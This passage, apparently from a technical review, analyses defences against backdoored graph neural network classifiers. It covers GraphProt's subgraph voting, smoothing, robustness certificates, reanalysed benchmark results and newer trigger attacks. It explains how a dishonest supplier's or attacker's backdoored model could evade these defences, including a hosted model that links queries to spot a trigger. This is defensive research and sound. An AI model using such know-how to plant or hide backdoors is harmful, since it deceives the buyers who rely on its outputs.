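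$$g(a) = \arg\max_{c} \Pr\left(f(a \oplus \varepsilon) = c\right)$$

where ε is the random string that marks which bits to flip. In practice the defender estimates these probabilities by classifying many copies and counting the answers. Wang and colleagues use 10,000 copies by default, mainly because they want to prove a guarantee. The GraphProt paper lists this method, which it calls RS, among white-box defences, but the vote itself needs only hard labels and works with any classifier.

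The noise does much more damage to a sparse graph than the value of β suggests. Dichlorobenzidine's 16 atoms form 120 pairs, of which 17 have bonds. With the default β = 0.7, a copy keeps about 12 of the real bonds and gains about 31 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its edges are noise. A higher β preserves more of the molecule, but also more of whatever the attacker changed. At β = 0.5 the edges are random, so an attacker gains nothing by changing them, because the model can use only the node features.

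A gentler variant only deletes edges. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, use separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges, so setting the probability of adding to zero leaves only deletion. They point out that random deletion weakens the influence of edges an attacker may have added, and that in many applications adding edges is easier for an attacker than deleting them. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) also uses only deletion, for a related reason, since flipping bits can fill a large, sparse graph with spurious edges.

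One advantage of smoothing over GraphProt's samplers is that every copy keeps all the atoms, so both of dichlorobenzidine's nitrogens are present in every vote, though often with the wrong neighbours. But every copy also keeps all five nodes of an injected trigger, with their features unchanged. If the backdoor responds to those features and not to the edges, neither flipping nor deleting edges will stop it, however many votes the defender takes.

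## The trigger size a vote provably withstands

A certificate is a proof that no trigger up to a stated size can change the vote's answer, whatever the trigger looks like and however the attacker trained the model. Whether a vote stops an attack depends on how much of its trigger the backdoor needs, which the buyer doesn't know. The proof therefore assumes the worst case, in which one trigger node in a subgraph is enough to decide that subgraph's vote. Yang and colleagues provide a certificate for GraphProt-R, the version of GraphProt that samples nodes at random.

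### Counting the samples that miss the trigger

The certificate applies to a sampler that draws nodes with replacement, so the same node can come up more than once. With s = 3 draws, a 16-atom molecule has 16³ = 4,096 equally likely samples. About 18% of them repeat an atom and give a subgraph of only one or two atoms.

Suppose the model returns class A for a share a of all possible samples from the clean graph, and the runner-up, class B, for a share b. The vote margin, a − b, is 1 if the model returns A for every sample and 0 if the two classes tie. The proof establishes how large the margin must be for A to win even after an attack. It relies on the fact that a sample containing no trigger node is the same subgraph as before the attack, so the model returns the same class for it.

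Take an injected trigger first. The attacker adds r nodes to a graph of n, and each draw then misses the trigger with probability n/(n + r). All s draws miss it with probability

$$m = \left(\frac{n}{n+r}\right)^{s}$$

The samples that miss the trigger are exactly the samples of the clean graph, so A still gets a share a of them and B a share b. In the worst case, every other sample goes to B. A then has ma of the vote and B has mb + (1 − m), so A wins if m(a − b) > 1 − m. Dividing by m gives the condition

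$$a - b > \left(\frac{n+r}{n}\right)^{s} - 1$$

An in-graph trigger alters r of the n nodes and adds none, so the chance of missing it is m = ((n − r)/n)^s. The remaining samples, a share 1 − m, contain at least one altered node. In the worst case they all voted for A before the attack and all vote for B after it. A loses 1 − m and B gains 1 − m, so A is safe if

$$a - b > 2\left(1 - \left(\frac{n-r}{n}\right)^{s}\right)$$

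The second condition is harder to meet for the same r because altering an atom both removes good samples and creates bad ones.

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) used the same mathematics earlier for poisoned training data. It studied bagging, in which a developer trains many models on random samples of the training set and lets them vote. Its conditions for an attacker who inserts or modifies training examples are the two above, with examples in place of nodes. GraphProt's first theorem has almost the same formula, though GraphProt's main paper does not cite this work.

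Both papers also subtract two small corrections from the margin, because a share of the samples must correspond to a whole number of samples. With 4,096 samples, the corrections total less than 0.0005, so a buyer can ignore them.

### Three or four nodes for a 16-atom molecule

GraphProt's default of p = 0.2 gives three draws for a 16-atom molecule. The table shows the margin that each trigger size would require.

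| Trigger nodes | Margin needed if the nodes are injected | Margin needed if existing nodes are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.35 |

A margin cannot exceed 1, so even a unanimous vote provably withstands at most four injected nodes or three altered ones. The certificate therefore does not cover the five-node triggers in most of GraphProt's experiments, though the vote may well defeat them in practice.

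For a unanimous vote, both conditions reduce to requiring that more than half of the samples miss the trigger. A trigger of five injected nodes fails this requirement, because 56% of three-node samples from the 21-node molecule contain at least one of those nodes.

The guarantee also depends slightly on the type of sampling. If the three atoms must all be different, a similar count certifies three injected nodes instead of four, and still three altered ones. A company that wants the published guarantee has to sample with replacement.

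Larger graphs do not help if p stays the same, because the samples grow with the graph. For a large graph and s = pn, the chance of missing r nodes is close to e^(−pr), which is above one half only if

$$r < \frac{\ln 2}{p}$$

At p = 0.2 the limit is about 3.5 nodes, so a network of 10,000 accounts is guaranteed to withstand three altered or injected accounts, which is about the same guarantee a small molecule gets. Halving p to 0.1 doubles the limit to about 6.9 nodes.

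Taking a small sample from a large graph raises the limit. For an average COLLAB network of 73 nodes, 14 draws certify at most three injected nodes, whereas three draws would certify up to 18. But a model would then have to identify a researcher's field from three of the 73 people. For a 16-atom molecule, two draws would cover five injected nodes if the margin exceeded 0.72, but a model given only two atoms would probably not produce a margin that large.

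The same formula can give a much larger bound for bagging. Jia and colleagues tested bagging on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and trained each model on a random 100 of them. A unanimous vote could withstand changes to as many as 414 images, because each sample would usually miss them all. Samples this small work for MNIST because 100 images are enough to train a usable digit classifier, but a model may not be able to classify a molecule from only a fifth of it.

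Jia and colleagues also prove that no larger guarantee is possible for bagging without some assumption about how the models learn. The same holds for a unanimous vote over subgraphs. A dishonest supplier could build a model that returns "not toxic" whenever a sample contains a node with one unusual feature value. If at least half the samples contain such a node, "not toxic" wins or ties. A certificate for larger triggers would have to rule out such models, and a buyer with only query access has no proof that the supplied model is not one of them.

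### A formula to correct before use

GraphProt's second theorem, which covers in-graph triggers, is wrong as printed in the accepted version of the paper. Leaving out the small corrections, the printed condition is

$$2\left(\frac{n-r}{n}\right)^{s} > 1 - (a - b)$$

The derivation above gives 2 − (a − b) on the right-hand side, as do GraphProt's first theorem when the number of nodes stays the same and Jia and colleagues' result for modified examples.

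When the vote is unanimous, the right-hand side of the printed condition is zero, so the condition holds for any r below n. It would certify a 16-atom molecule even after an attacker had altered 15 of its atoms. The condition also holds for small triggers when the vote is tied, although a single changed sample can then decide the result.

The supplier's model from the previous example refutes the printed condition. Suppose that model votes "toxic" on every sample of a clean molecule, and the attacker gives eight of the 16 atoms the unusual feature value. Only one sample in eight misses all the altered atoms, so "not toxic" gets 87.5% of the vote, even though the printed condition would have certified "toxic".

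This may be only a misprint. Yang and colleagues published their proof in a separate document, and checking it and the version in the conference proceedings could show whether the error goes deeper. The error matters beyond the theory because they also used this condition to score their experiments on certified robustness. A company that writes its own software should use the version with "2 −".

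The theorems guarantee safety against triggers "smaller than r", but the derivation also covers triggers of exactly r nodes. The first theorem requires its condition to hold for every attacked graph of up to n + r nodes, including those where the trigger mixes new nodes with altered ones. Under that requirement, a unanimous vote on the 16-atom molecule certifies three nodes, not four. The four-node guarantee applies only if the attacker adds nodes and leaves the bonds between existing atoms unchanged.

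### Why five votes prove nothing

The shares a and b cover all 4,096 possible samples, but a company would normally query only some of them. It has to estimate the margin from the votes it has and allow for sampling error.

Both GraphProt-R and bagging sample independently, so the number of votes for A follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Jia and colleagues use, turns that number into a lower bound on the true share. If all K votes are for A, the 95% lower bound L is the share that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

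$$L^{K} = 0.05, \qquad L = 0.05^{1/K}$$

If all five of GraphProt's default votes agree, L is 0.55. With two classes, B's share is then at most 0.45, so the company can count on a margin of only 0.10. Certification requires a margin of 0.20 against one injected node and 0.35 against one altered node, so five unanimous votes cannot certify the prediction against even a one-node trigger.

Strictly, the bound should be a little lower still, because the company uses the same votes to choose which class to test. Jia and colleagues account for this by dividing the 5% allowance for error among the classes. With two classes, five unanimous votes then give a lower bound of 0.48, which is too low to establish that A would win a full vote.

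More queries fix this, but the number needed rises steeply near the limit. Under the simpler bound, certifying one injected node in the 16-atom molecule takes six unanimous votes, three nodes take 17 and four take 127. For altered nodes, one takes eight votes, two take 17 and three take 81. Real votes are seldom unanimous. If 900 of 1,000 samples vote for A, the lower bound is about 0.88 and the margin about 0.77, which is enough to certify three injected nodes or two altered ones.

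This is why Yang and colleagues used K = 1,000 when they measured certified accuracy, but only K = 5 in the main tests that produced the low attack success rates. A company that pays per query should not assume that five queries will give it both those low rates and the certificates.

For a small molecule, the company could calculate the margin exactly by querying every possible subgraph. The order of the draws makes no difference to the model, so the 4,096 samples contain only 696 different sets of one, two or three atoms. The company would query each set once and weight the result by the number of samples that produce it. The number of sets grows quickly with the sample size, so this is practical only for very small graphs.

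### Checking a suspect graph

The certificate starts from a clean graph, which researchers have because they add the triggers themselves. When the model is in use, the company sees only the 21-node graph and does not know whether five of its nodes are a trigger. If it applied the certificate to that graph, it would learn how many more nodes an attacker could add without changing the answer, which does not help if the trigger is already there.

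The company needs to know whether its answer would have been the same without the trigger, and it can find out by running the argument in reverse. Let n′ be the number of nodes in the graph it received, and let a′ and b′ be the shares of samples for the leading class and the runner-up. Choose any r nodes. A share m = ((n′ − r)/n′)^s of samples misses all of them. At most 1 − m of the votes for A can come from samples that contain one of the chosen nodes, so at least a′ − (1 − m) come from samples that contain none. B has at most b′ votes among those same samples. Class A therefore still leads among them if

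$$a' - b' > 1 - \left(\frac{n'-r}{n'}\right)^{s}$$

The samples that contain none of the chosen nodes are exactly those the company would draw if those nodes were not in the graph. If the condition holds, removing any r nodes leaves the answer unchanged, so the company does not need to know which nodes are suspicious.

Jia and colleagues give this formula for an attacker who deletes training examples. The abstention rule that follows is a new calculation based on that formula. It does not come from their paper or from GraphProt, and it appears to be untested on graph classifiers.

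1. Choose r, the largest trigger to guard against.
2. Sample K subgraphs of the incoming graph with replacement, without filtering it first, and query the model on each.
3. Calculate a 95% lower bound on the vote margin.
4. Return the leading class if the bound exceeds the right-hand side of the condition. Otherwise give no answer and send the case for a laboratory test or human review.

For the 21-node molecule, p = 0.2 gives four draws. To guard against five injected nodes, the margin must exceed 1 − (16/21)⁴, or 0.66. With two classes, 17 unanimous votes are enough, as are 90 matching votes out of 100.

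Suppose the backdoor needs only one trigger node and the model otherwise votes "toxic". About 66% of samples contain a trigger node and produce a "not toxic" vote, which gives a margin of about 0.33. An ordinary majority vote would usually return the attacker's answer, but under the abstention rule the company would almost certainly withhold it.

The rule can cover five injected nodes, while the original certificate stops at four, because the rule only has to detect a successful attack afterwards and the certificate has to rule out every successful attack on a molecule in advance. A small trigger that changes the answer cannot also produce an overwhelming majority, because too many samples miss it. The attacker can still force an abstention, so a customer who sends enough triggered graphs could fill up the laboratory's queue.

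In-graph triggers are harder to handle. If an attacker alters five of the 16 atoms, removing them leaves the other 11, not the original molecule. With three draws and a margin above 0.68, the company can show that its answer matches a vote over those 11 atoms. Showing that it matches a vote over the original molecule would require meeting the stricter in-graph condition, which is impossible with five altered atoms.

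The rule will also reject many clean molecules. Suppose again that the model votes "toxic" on dichlorobenzidine only when a sample contains one of its two nitrogens. With three draws, "not toxic" gets 67% of the vote and "toxic" gets 33%, a margin of 0.34. The company would abstain if it were guarding against five nodes, which is a good outcome here because "not toxic" is wrong. But a service that abstains on most molecules is of little use, so the company should measure the abstention rate on its own clean molecules before it chooses r.

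The 95% confidence level applies to each submission. Each time an attacker resubmits the same graph, the company draws new random samples and has up to a one in 20 chance of returning an answer it should have withheld. A stricter level requires few extra votes. At the 99.9% level that Zhang and colleagues use for their own certificate, the 21-node molecule needs 38 unanimous votes instead of 17.

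### Conditions the proof depends on

The certificate applies only if the votes before and after the attack use the same number of draws, s. At p = 0.2, GraphProt makes three draws for a graph of 15 to 19 nodes and four for a graph of 20 to 24. Adding four nodes to a 16-atom molecule raises s from three to four, so the certificate no longer applies. A company can avoid this by using the same s for every graph, though a number that suits small molecules may be too small for large ones. The abstention rule avoids the problem by using the incoming graph's s for both votes, so its guarantee here refers to a vote with four draws over the 16 original atoms.

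The proof also requires the filter to be off, because a trigger can influence which nodes the filter deletes, as in the dichlorobenzidine example. Samples that miss the trigger would then no longer match samples of the clean graph. The proof doesn't extend to the two GraphProt samplers that use clusters, because an attacker can shape the clusters so that every sample contains part of the trigger.

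A trigger can also alter node features in samples that don't include it. Chemists often describe an atom partly by how many neighbours it has or whether it belongs to a ring. If the company calculates those features from the whole graph, attaching a trigger to five atoms changes the features of all five. Zhang and colleagues recalculate such features for each subgraph. A company using GraphProt-R would need to do the same or count every affected atom as part of the trigger, which would soon make the trigger larger than the certified size.

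The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same subgraph, which is reasonable for a file on the company's own computers. But a supplier who hosts the model could link the queries for one molecule, look for the trigger across all of them, and return the target class for every subgraph once the trigger appeared. Every vote would then be "not toxic", and both the majority vote and the abstention rule would pass the molecule. Mixing queries from different customers in random order would make this attack harder but would not restore the guarantee.

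Even when all these conditions hold, the certificate guarantees only that the attack does not change the vote's answer, which may have been wrong from the start. The vote's wrong answer for dichlorobenzidine, for example, has a margin of 0.34, which is enough to certify it against one injected node. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by training a model to call nearly all small fragments "not toxic". The votes would be close to unanimous and the certificates excellent. A company should therefore never report a certificate without the vote's accuracy for each class.

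### Certificates for edges alone

Zhang and colleagues' earlier vote, which keeps a random 10% of a graph's node pairs and removes all edges between the others, has a certificate of its own. A graph with n nodes has S = n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each sample keeps z of them. Rewiring T nodes changes at most R = T(T − 1)/2 pairs. If L is the lower bound on the leading class's share, the answer is safe when

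$$\frac{\binom{S-R}{z}}{\binom{S}{z}} > 1.5 - L$$

The left-hand side is the chance that a sample keeps none of the changed pairs. With two classes, the requirement is the same as the in-graph condition for GraphProt-R, with pairs of nodes in place of single nodes.

The certified triggers are just as small. Zhang and colleagues take 100 votes at 99.9% confidence, for which the formula gives a maximum trigger size of three nodes, both for a 16-atom molecule and for a Twitter graph of 63 users. Unlimited votes would raise the maximum only to four. They report that every certified trigger on their Twitter data was smaller than 10% of the average graph. The guarantee also covers less than GraphProt's, because it applies only to changes in edges between existing nodes, not to added nodes or changes to an atom's element.

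The certificate holds for any model, including a supplied one with a backdoor. It is compatible with the attack's 97% success rate against the vote on a model trained on whole graphs, because the trigger doesn't need to change a vote that already returns the target class for the clean graph.

### Certificates without sampling error

If a company divides the graph into fixed groups, it can count every vote instead of estimating the result, so the guarantee holds with certainty rather than only at some confidence level. The certified defence in the federated-learning paper by Yang and colleagues works this way.

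The simplest version assigns each node to one group, using a rule that does not depend on the rest of the graph, and runs the model on each group as a separate subgraph. A trigger of r nodes can then affect at most r groups. Each affected vote can move from the leading answer A to another answer B, which narrows the gap between them by two. The trigger therefore cannot change the result if A leads by more than 2r votes.

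To withstand three trigger nodes, the company needs at least seven groups and a unanimous vote. Seven groups require seven queries, compared with 81 for GraphProt-R against three altered nodes. But the groups are small, averaging just over two atoms for a 16-atom molecule. Five trigger nodes would require 11 groups, most of them with a single atom. The abstention rule covers five injected nodes with samples of up to four, so random sampling is the better choice against five nodes if the company can make enough queries.

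The rule for forming groups should also use a secret key, so that customers can't predict the groups. If the rule uses only the nodes' numbers, a customer who knows it can renumber the molecule until the groups suit an attack.

Yang and colleagues say their defence suits any backdoored federated model, and a business could in principle apply the same kind of vote to a model it bought. *AGNNCert* also offers a deterministic guarantee against combined changes to edges, nodes and node features, whether the model classifies single nodes or whole graphs. Because this guarantee concerns changes to the input, it could also suit a fixed model. With either defence, the business would first have to check that the model can classify the pieces of a graph.

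Other certificates protect the training process. PGNNCert, the method in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), divides each training graph into subgraphs, sorts them into groups and trains a separate classifier for each group. The classifiers then vote. The method resembles bagging and limits how many classifiers a poisoned graph can influence. The supplier would have to run it, because a buyer cannot add it to a finished model. It therefore helps if an outsider poisoned the data but not if the supplier is the attacker.

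*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) certifies models against poisoned node features, including backdoors. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn, to analyse how training would respond to the poison. The certificates are white-box, so they cannot be computed with query access alone.

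*Flexible Noise Based Robustness Certification Against Backdoor Attacks in Graph Neural Networks* (Kato, Meguro and colleagues, 2025) bases its certificate on random noise. The calculation depends only on the size of the attacker's change, so it works for graphs of different sizes and takes less computation than the method the paper compares it with. The paper also considers how robustness varies with the amount of poisoning. A buyer would need to confirm that the method does not require noise during training, because that would again make the defence depend on the supplier.

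| Certificate | Changes it covers | Use on a fixed supplied model |
|---|---|---|
| GraphProt-R | Injected nodes, or altered features and edges of existing nodes | Yes, with hard labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Edges between existing nodes | Yes, but accuracy may collapse without retraining |
| Fixed groups of nodes | Injected or altered nodes | Yes, if the model can classify very small groups |
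| AGNNCert | Edges, nodes and node features | Possible in principle, if the model can classify the pieces |
| PGNNCert | Poisoned training graphs | No, it trains new classifiers |
| Gosch and colleagues | Poisoned node features | No, it needs white-box access |
| Kato and colleagues | Backdoor changes of limited size | Only if it needs no special training |

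## How the defences performed, and against which attacks

A vote that provably withstands only three or four trigger nodes may still stop larger triggers in practice. Yang and colleagues tested GraphProt mainly against five-node triggers, on six public data sets and three GNN designs. GCN averages the vectors of neighbouring nodes, GraphSAGE combines a sample of them, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

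The AIDS, DHFR and NCI1 data sets contain small molecules, ENZYMES and PROTEINS contain protein structures, and COLLAB contains collaboration networks. Yang and colleagues trained the models on two-thirds of each data set and tested the defences on the rest. They ran GTA against all 18 combinations of data set and GNN, and ran the subgraph backdoor attack (SBA) and Motif-Backdoor against GCN alone, for a total of 30 tests. GraphProt used five votes per graph, with p = 0.2.

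The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for GCN on AIDS.

| Model and defence | GTA | SBA | Motif-Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 99.8 | 59.2 | 96.5 |
| Clean, no defence | 16.5 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| GraphProt-R | 19.5 | 17.6 | 21.4 |
| GraphProt-T | 14.2 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| GraphProt-TF | 5.8 | 18.9 | 13.2 |
| GNNSecurer | 21.2 | 19.5 | 14.2 |
| Fine-pruning | 35.9 | 44.6 | 37.1 |
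| RS (randomized smoothing) | 40.5 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

All three versions of GraphProt stop most of the attacks using only hard labels. GNNSecurer performs almost as well, but it needs access to the model's internals. The main paper gives no settings for the three rival defences, so readers can't tell whether they were performing at their best.

### Averages that do not match the tables

The averages in the paper's text are unreliable. The text gives eight averages for the GTA tests, an ASR and an accuracy loss for each defence, but four of them match the results on AIDS alone. Its ASRs for the other two attacks are averages for SBA only. The next table gives averages recalculated from the full results. The accuracy loss is the clean model's accuracy minus the defended model's, in percentage points, averaged over all 30 tests.

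| Model and defence | ASR, GTA | ASR, SBA | ASR, Motif-Backdoor | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no defence | 93.9 | 72.5 | 89.8 | 1.5 |
| Clean, no defence | 16.2 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 0 |
| GraphProt-R | 21.4 | 20.9 | 20.2 | 3.9 |
| GraphProt-T | 16.1 | 11.9 | 15.0 | 3.3 |
| GraphProt-TF | 16.9 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 6.3 |
| GNNSecurer | 21.2 | 24.3 | 18.0 | 6.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 30.1 | 39.7 | 39.8 | 10.7 |
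| RS | 39.8 | 26.1 | 31.1 | 1.0 |

The mistakes do not all favour GraphProt. Its three versions average 18.2% against GTA, slightly better than the 19.7% in the text. The mistakes are most unfavourable to GNNSecurer, because the text gives its accuracy loss in the GTA tests as 9.7 points, while the tables give 5.9.

The preprint *Defense-as-a-Service* claims that GraphProt cuts the ASR by 86.48% on average. Its tables show a cut of about 80%, or about 84% if the best of the three versions is chosen after each test. A buyer has to choose a version beforehand. On these results, that should be T, which has the lowest average ASR against every attack and loses the least accuracy. But R is the only version with a certificate, and it has the highest average ASR against every attack.

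### A clean model behind the same vote

T lowers the average ASR to a clean model's level against GTA, but leaves it at nearly twice that level against SBA and Motif-Backdoor.

That gap may not come from the backdoor. The clean model in these tests classifies whole graphs, whereas the defended model classifies fragments and makes more mistakes, some of which assign the target class. The right comparison is with a clean model that uses the same filter and vote, which neither version of the paper reports. If such a model also had an ASR of 12% under SBA, T would have removed the backdoor's entire effect, but if its ASR were 6%, the backdoor would still account for about half of the remaining successes.

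It is also unclear which graphs the ASR counts, because the paper divides successful trials by all trials without defining a trial. On NCI1, whose two classes are almost equal in size, the clean GCN in the SBA tests misclassifies 33.9% of untriggered graphs, yet its ASR is only 9.3%. If it misclassifies just 9.3% of the non-target class, it must misclassify about 58% of the target class to reach an overall error rate of 33.9%, which is worse than chance. The trigger could be pushing graphs away from the target class, but more likely Yang and colleagues counted only graphs that the model had classified correctly before they added the trigger.

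### Accuracy compared with the largest class

An accuracy loss of three points can be significant, because a model that always predicts the largest class already gets many graphs right. The class shares below are for the standard releases of the data sets. The accuracies, in per cent, come from the GTA tests on GCN in *Defense-as-a-Service*.

| Data set | Share of largest class | Clean GCN | GraphProt-T |
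|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 80 | 92.4 | 90.5 |
| DHFR | 61 | 73.2 | 70.3 |
| PROTEINS | 60 | 71.3 | 67.7 |
| COLLAB | 52 | 69.8 | 64.7 |
| NCI1 | 50 | 67.5 | 64.8 |
| ENZYMES | 17 | 69.9 | 67.1 |

The vote beats the trivial answer in every case. On PROTEINS, however, the clean model beats that answer by less than 12 points, and T loses 3.6 of those points, almost a third of the margin. The results on COLLAB are similar.

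On AIDS, the overall accuracy could hide a high error rate on the smaller class. T is wrong on 9.5% of the compounds, and that class makes up only 20% of them. If all the errors fell on that class, T would misclassify nearly half of it. The paper doesn't give accuracy by class, so readers can't rule this out.

The ENZYMES result is surprisingly good. The vote loses less than three points, even though there are six classes and each subgraph holds only about a fifth of a protein's nodes. Yang and colleagues may have used a two-class task instead, because the study they cite for ENZYMES is about telling enzymes from non-enzymes. If so, 67% accuracy would be much less impressive. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) reports 59.2% for a clean GCN on the six-class version, more than ten points below the accuracy here without the vote.

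### What the settings change

Yang and colleagues varied GraphProt's settings one at a time, mostly using GTA and a GCN trained on AIDS.

As the number of subgraphs K increased from 1 to 22, the ASR fell to about 19% for R, 14% for T and 6% for TF, while accuracy rose and then levelled off. The preprint reports a similar fall, but contradicts this in a later sentence and a caption, which have the ASR rising with K. The fall for R is further evidence that GTA usually needs more than one of its nodes, because extra votes would otherwise help the attacker. The curves for T and TF are harder to interpret, because K also changes the size of their subgraphs.

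A larger sampling share p raised both the accuracy and the ASR of GraphProt-R, and accuracy rose faster. Yang and colleagues chose p = 20% as a compromise. Their chart runs up to p = 100%, where every subgraph is the whole filtered graph if GraphProt-R draws each node only once. That end of the curve should therefore show how the filter performs without the vote, which the rest of the paper doesn't show. The text doesn't give the value at that point.

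The paper reports that TF gave the best balance when it kept about 80% of the feature dimensions. It chose both defaults using the attack success rate of a known attack on the AIDS dataset, then reported results on AIDS with the same attack. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tune the defence that way.

Trigger size had the clearest effect, and the vote alone could explain why ASR rose sharply at about eight nodes. If the backdoor needs two altered nodes and R draws three of a molecule's 16 nodes, then with five altered nodes, 21% of samples contain at least two of them, and the attacker wins 7% of five-sample majority votes. The attacker wins 32% with seven altered nodes, 50% with eight and 83% with ten. This calculation leaves out the filter, so the sharp rise is not evidence that the filter failed.

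The shape of the trigger made only a marginal difference when Yang and colleagues tried SBA with four kinds of five-node subgraph, including random ones and one with every pair of nodes joined. R did somewhat worse against a pattern in which a few nodes hold most of the edges.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of clean graphs for which the vote is right and the certificate holds. With 1,000 votes per graph, GraphProt-R's certified accuracy was highest when p was about 20%, reaching 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1. Both figures fell towards zero as p approached 60%.

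These figures are low. A model that always predicted the larger class would be right on 80% of AIDS graphs and 50% of NCI1 graphs, and no trigger of any size could change its answers. The figures are also hard to interpret because the paper does not give the trigger size they cover, and certifying against a one-node trigger is much easier than certifying against a three-node trigger.

Yang and colleagues report them alongside a "defence accuracy" of 56.4% on AIDS and 40.3% on NCI1. This is the accuracy on triggered graphs that meet the certificate's condition for in-graph triggers. The paper misprints that condition. If their software used the misprinted formula, it accepted too many graphs, and both percentages are too high.

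### How far the results can be trusted

The gap between an undefended ASR of 94% and a defended one of 16% is too large to be chance. Smaller differences are less certain, since neither version of the paper gives confidence intervals or the number of repeats for each test. A third of the six-class ENZYMES set is 200 graphs, about 167 of them outside the target class. On 167 graphs, an ASR of 10% to 14% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the difference between TF's 9.7% and T's 14.3% under GTA could be chance.

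The differences between the paper's preprint and published version give some idea of how noisy the results are. Several results for R changed without explanation, by as much as 6.7 points. The largest change was against GTA on AIDS with GraphSAGE, where the ASR rose from 20.6% to 27.3%.

All these results come from one group, which designed the defence, planted the backdoors and set up the rival methods. Replication by an independent group would be more informative than results from the same group on a seventh data set.

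*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them for images, and many of the faults it lists apply here. It found that only about 58% of defences had been tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. GraphProt has not been tested this way, and its certificate makes up for that only when triggers are very small. *SoK* also found that papers rarely report running time and usually ignore how a defence affects a clean model. GraphProt's tests leave out both.

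The review's most worrying finding is that defences that work on small benchmarks can fail on larger ones. Abad and colleagues reran a selection of published defences on images. Two did well on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs). On the much larger ImageNet-1K, only Metasift brought the ASR close to zero while keeping good accuracy. The others let attacks through or ruined the model. Graphs differ from images, but GraphProt's experiments include nothing resembling a network of thousands of accounts.

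### Triggers that look like ordinary data

All three attacks in GraphProt's tests date from 2022 or earlier. Later attacks make the trigger harder to notice. UGBA trains its trigger nodes to have features similar to the attacked node's. DPGBA trains its trigger generator against a second network trained to tell trigger nodes from real ones.

Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DMGNN* that defences that compare feature distributions miss "in-distribution" triggers, which match the clean data. GraphProt's feature clustering makes this kind of comparison within a single graph.

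*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (Liu and Li, 2025) presents a newer attack, CP-GBA. The attacker collects real subgraphs around nodes of the target class, groups similar ones and keeps a few typical examples as a pool of triggers. Further training makes these triggers work on models the attacker has never seen. For each node under attack, the attacker picks the trigger whose nodes most resemble it. Twenty triggers of five nodes each were enough in the paper's tests.

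Liu and Li measured CP-GBA and the earlier attacks on models that classify single nodes. The table shows the ASR, in per cent, on Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers. Prune is the filter for dissimilar neighbours, OD is the filter for badly reconstructed nodes, and RIGBD retrains the model after dropping edges at random.

| Defence | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 70 | 67 | 96 |
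| Prune | 39 | 63 | 68 | 97 |
| OD | 36 | 69 | 67 | 96 |
| RIGBD | 24 | 39 | 45 | 90 |

The two filters nearly halve GTA's success, hardly affect UGBA and DPGBA, and have no effect on CP-GBA. The undefended rates for the older attacks look low because Liu and Li averaged over models trained in several different ways, including without labels. On a GAT trained with labels in the usual way, UGBA and DPGBA both succeeded more than 92% of the time.

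None of these studies tested GraphProt against UGBA, DPGBA or CP-GBA, so what follows is inference. GraphProt's filter would probably miss their triggers, since it deletes only nodes that stand out. The vote might still work against UGBA and DPGBA, because if each trigger node looks ordinary, the backdoor has to respond to several of them together, and small samples seldom contain several.

CP-GBA could be harder for the vote to defend against. Its triggers start as real pieces of target-class data, so a single trigger node may already be weak evidence for the target class. In the toxicity example, the attacker would attach a fragment typical of harmless compounds. Any sample containing part of that fragment would look slightly more harmless to the model, whether or not the model had a backdoor.

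### Clean labels and feature triggers

In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds triggers only to training graphs that already belong to the target class, so every label remains correct. Khan and colleagues describe one such attack on graph classifiers, by Xiaobao Wang and colleagues, in which the triggers are added to training graphs that are hard for the model to classify. Those graphs contain little other information that identifies their class, so the model relies on the trigger.

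Clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned training examples keep their correct labels, are a problem for defences that search the training data for mislabelled examples. They affect GraphProt less because it does not use the training data. GraphProt still receives a graph containing a trigger, and its vote should perform the same as it would against that trigger planted with false labels. This is also an inference, as GraphProt's tests include no clean-label attack.

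Feature-only triggers threaten GraphProt more directly. They change node features but not edges, so clustering by edges cannot detect them. A filter that deletes only nodes picked out by both clusterings would remove trigger nodes only by chance. Du and colleagues name SPEAR as an attack of this kind that defeats RIGBD.

The vote relies on the trigger occupying a small part of the graph, but a feature trigger can easily cover all of it. If the attacker makes the same slight change to one feature of all 16 atoms, every sample contains the full change, so neither R nor T can dilute it. TF sometimes blanks out that feature, but too rarely to change most votes. The certificate doesn't help either, because it counts all 16 atoms as altered.

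### BadImplant and injected triggers

BadImplant is the closest of these attacks to the running example. It targets whole-graph classifiers and adds new nodes, leaving the original graph intact. The attacker poisons the training data to plant several triggers at once, each with its own target class. Each trigger is a random subgraph, with random features if the data set has features. In the standard setting, a single edge joins it to the host graph.

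Khan and colleagues used larger graphs than most of those in GraphProt's tests. Their version of CIFAR-10 turns each photograph into a graph of about 118 nodes, each representing a patch of similar pixels. When they planted three triggers in a GCN, each succeeded more than 99.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Triggers only 2% the size of the average graph, or about two nodes, still succeeded at least 99% of the time. These rates are slightly inflated because the researchers added triggers to every test graph, including those already in the target class. With ten equal classes, a perfect model with no backdoor would have a measured attack success rate of 10%.

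They then tried two defences, fine-pruning and a form of randomized smoothing that adds random noise to the node features of 100 copies of a graph and takes the majority answer.

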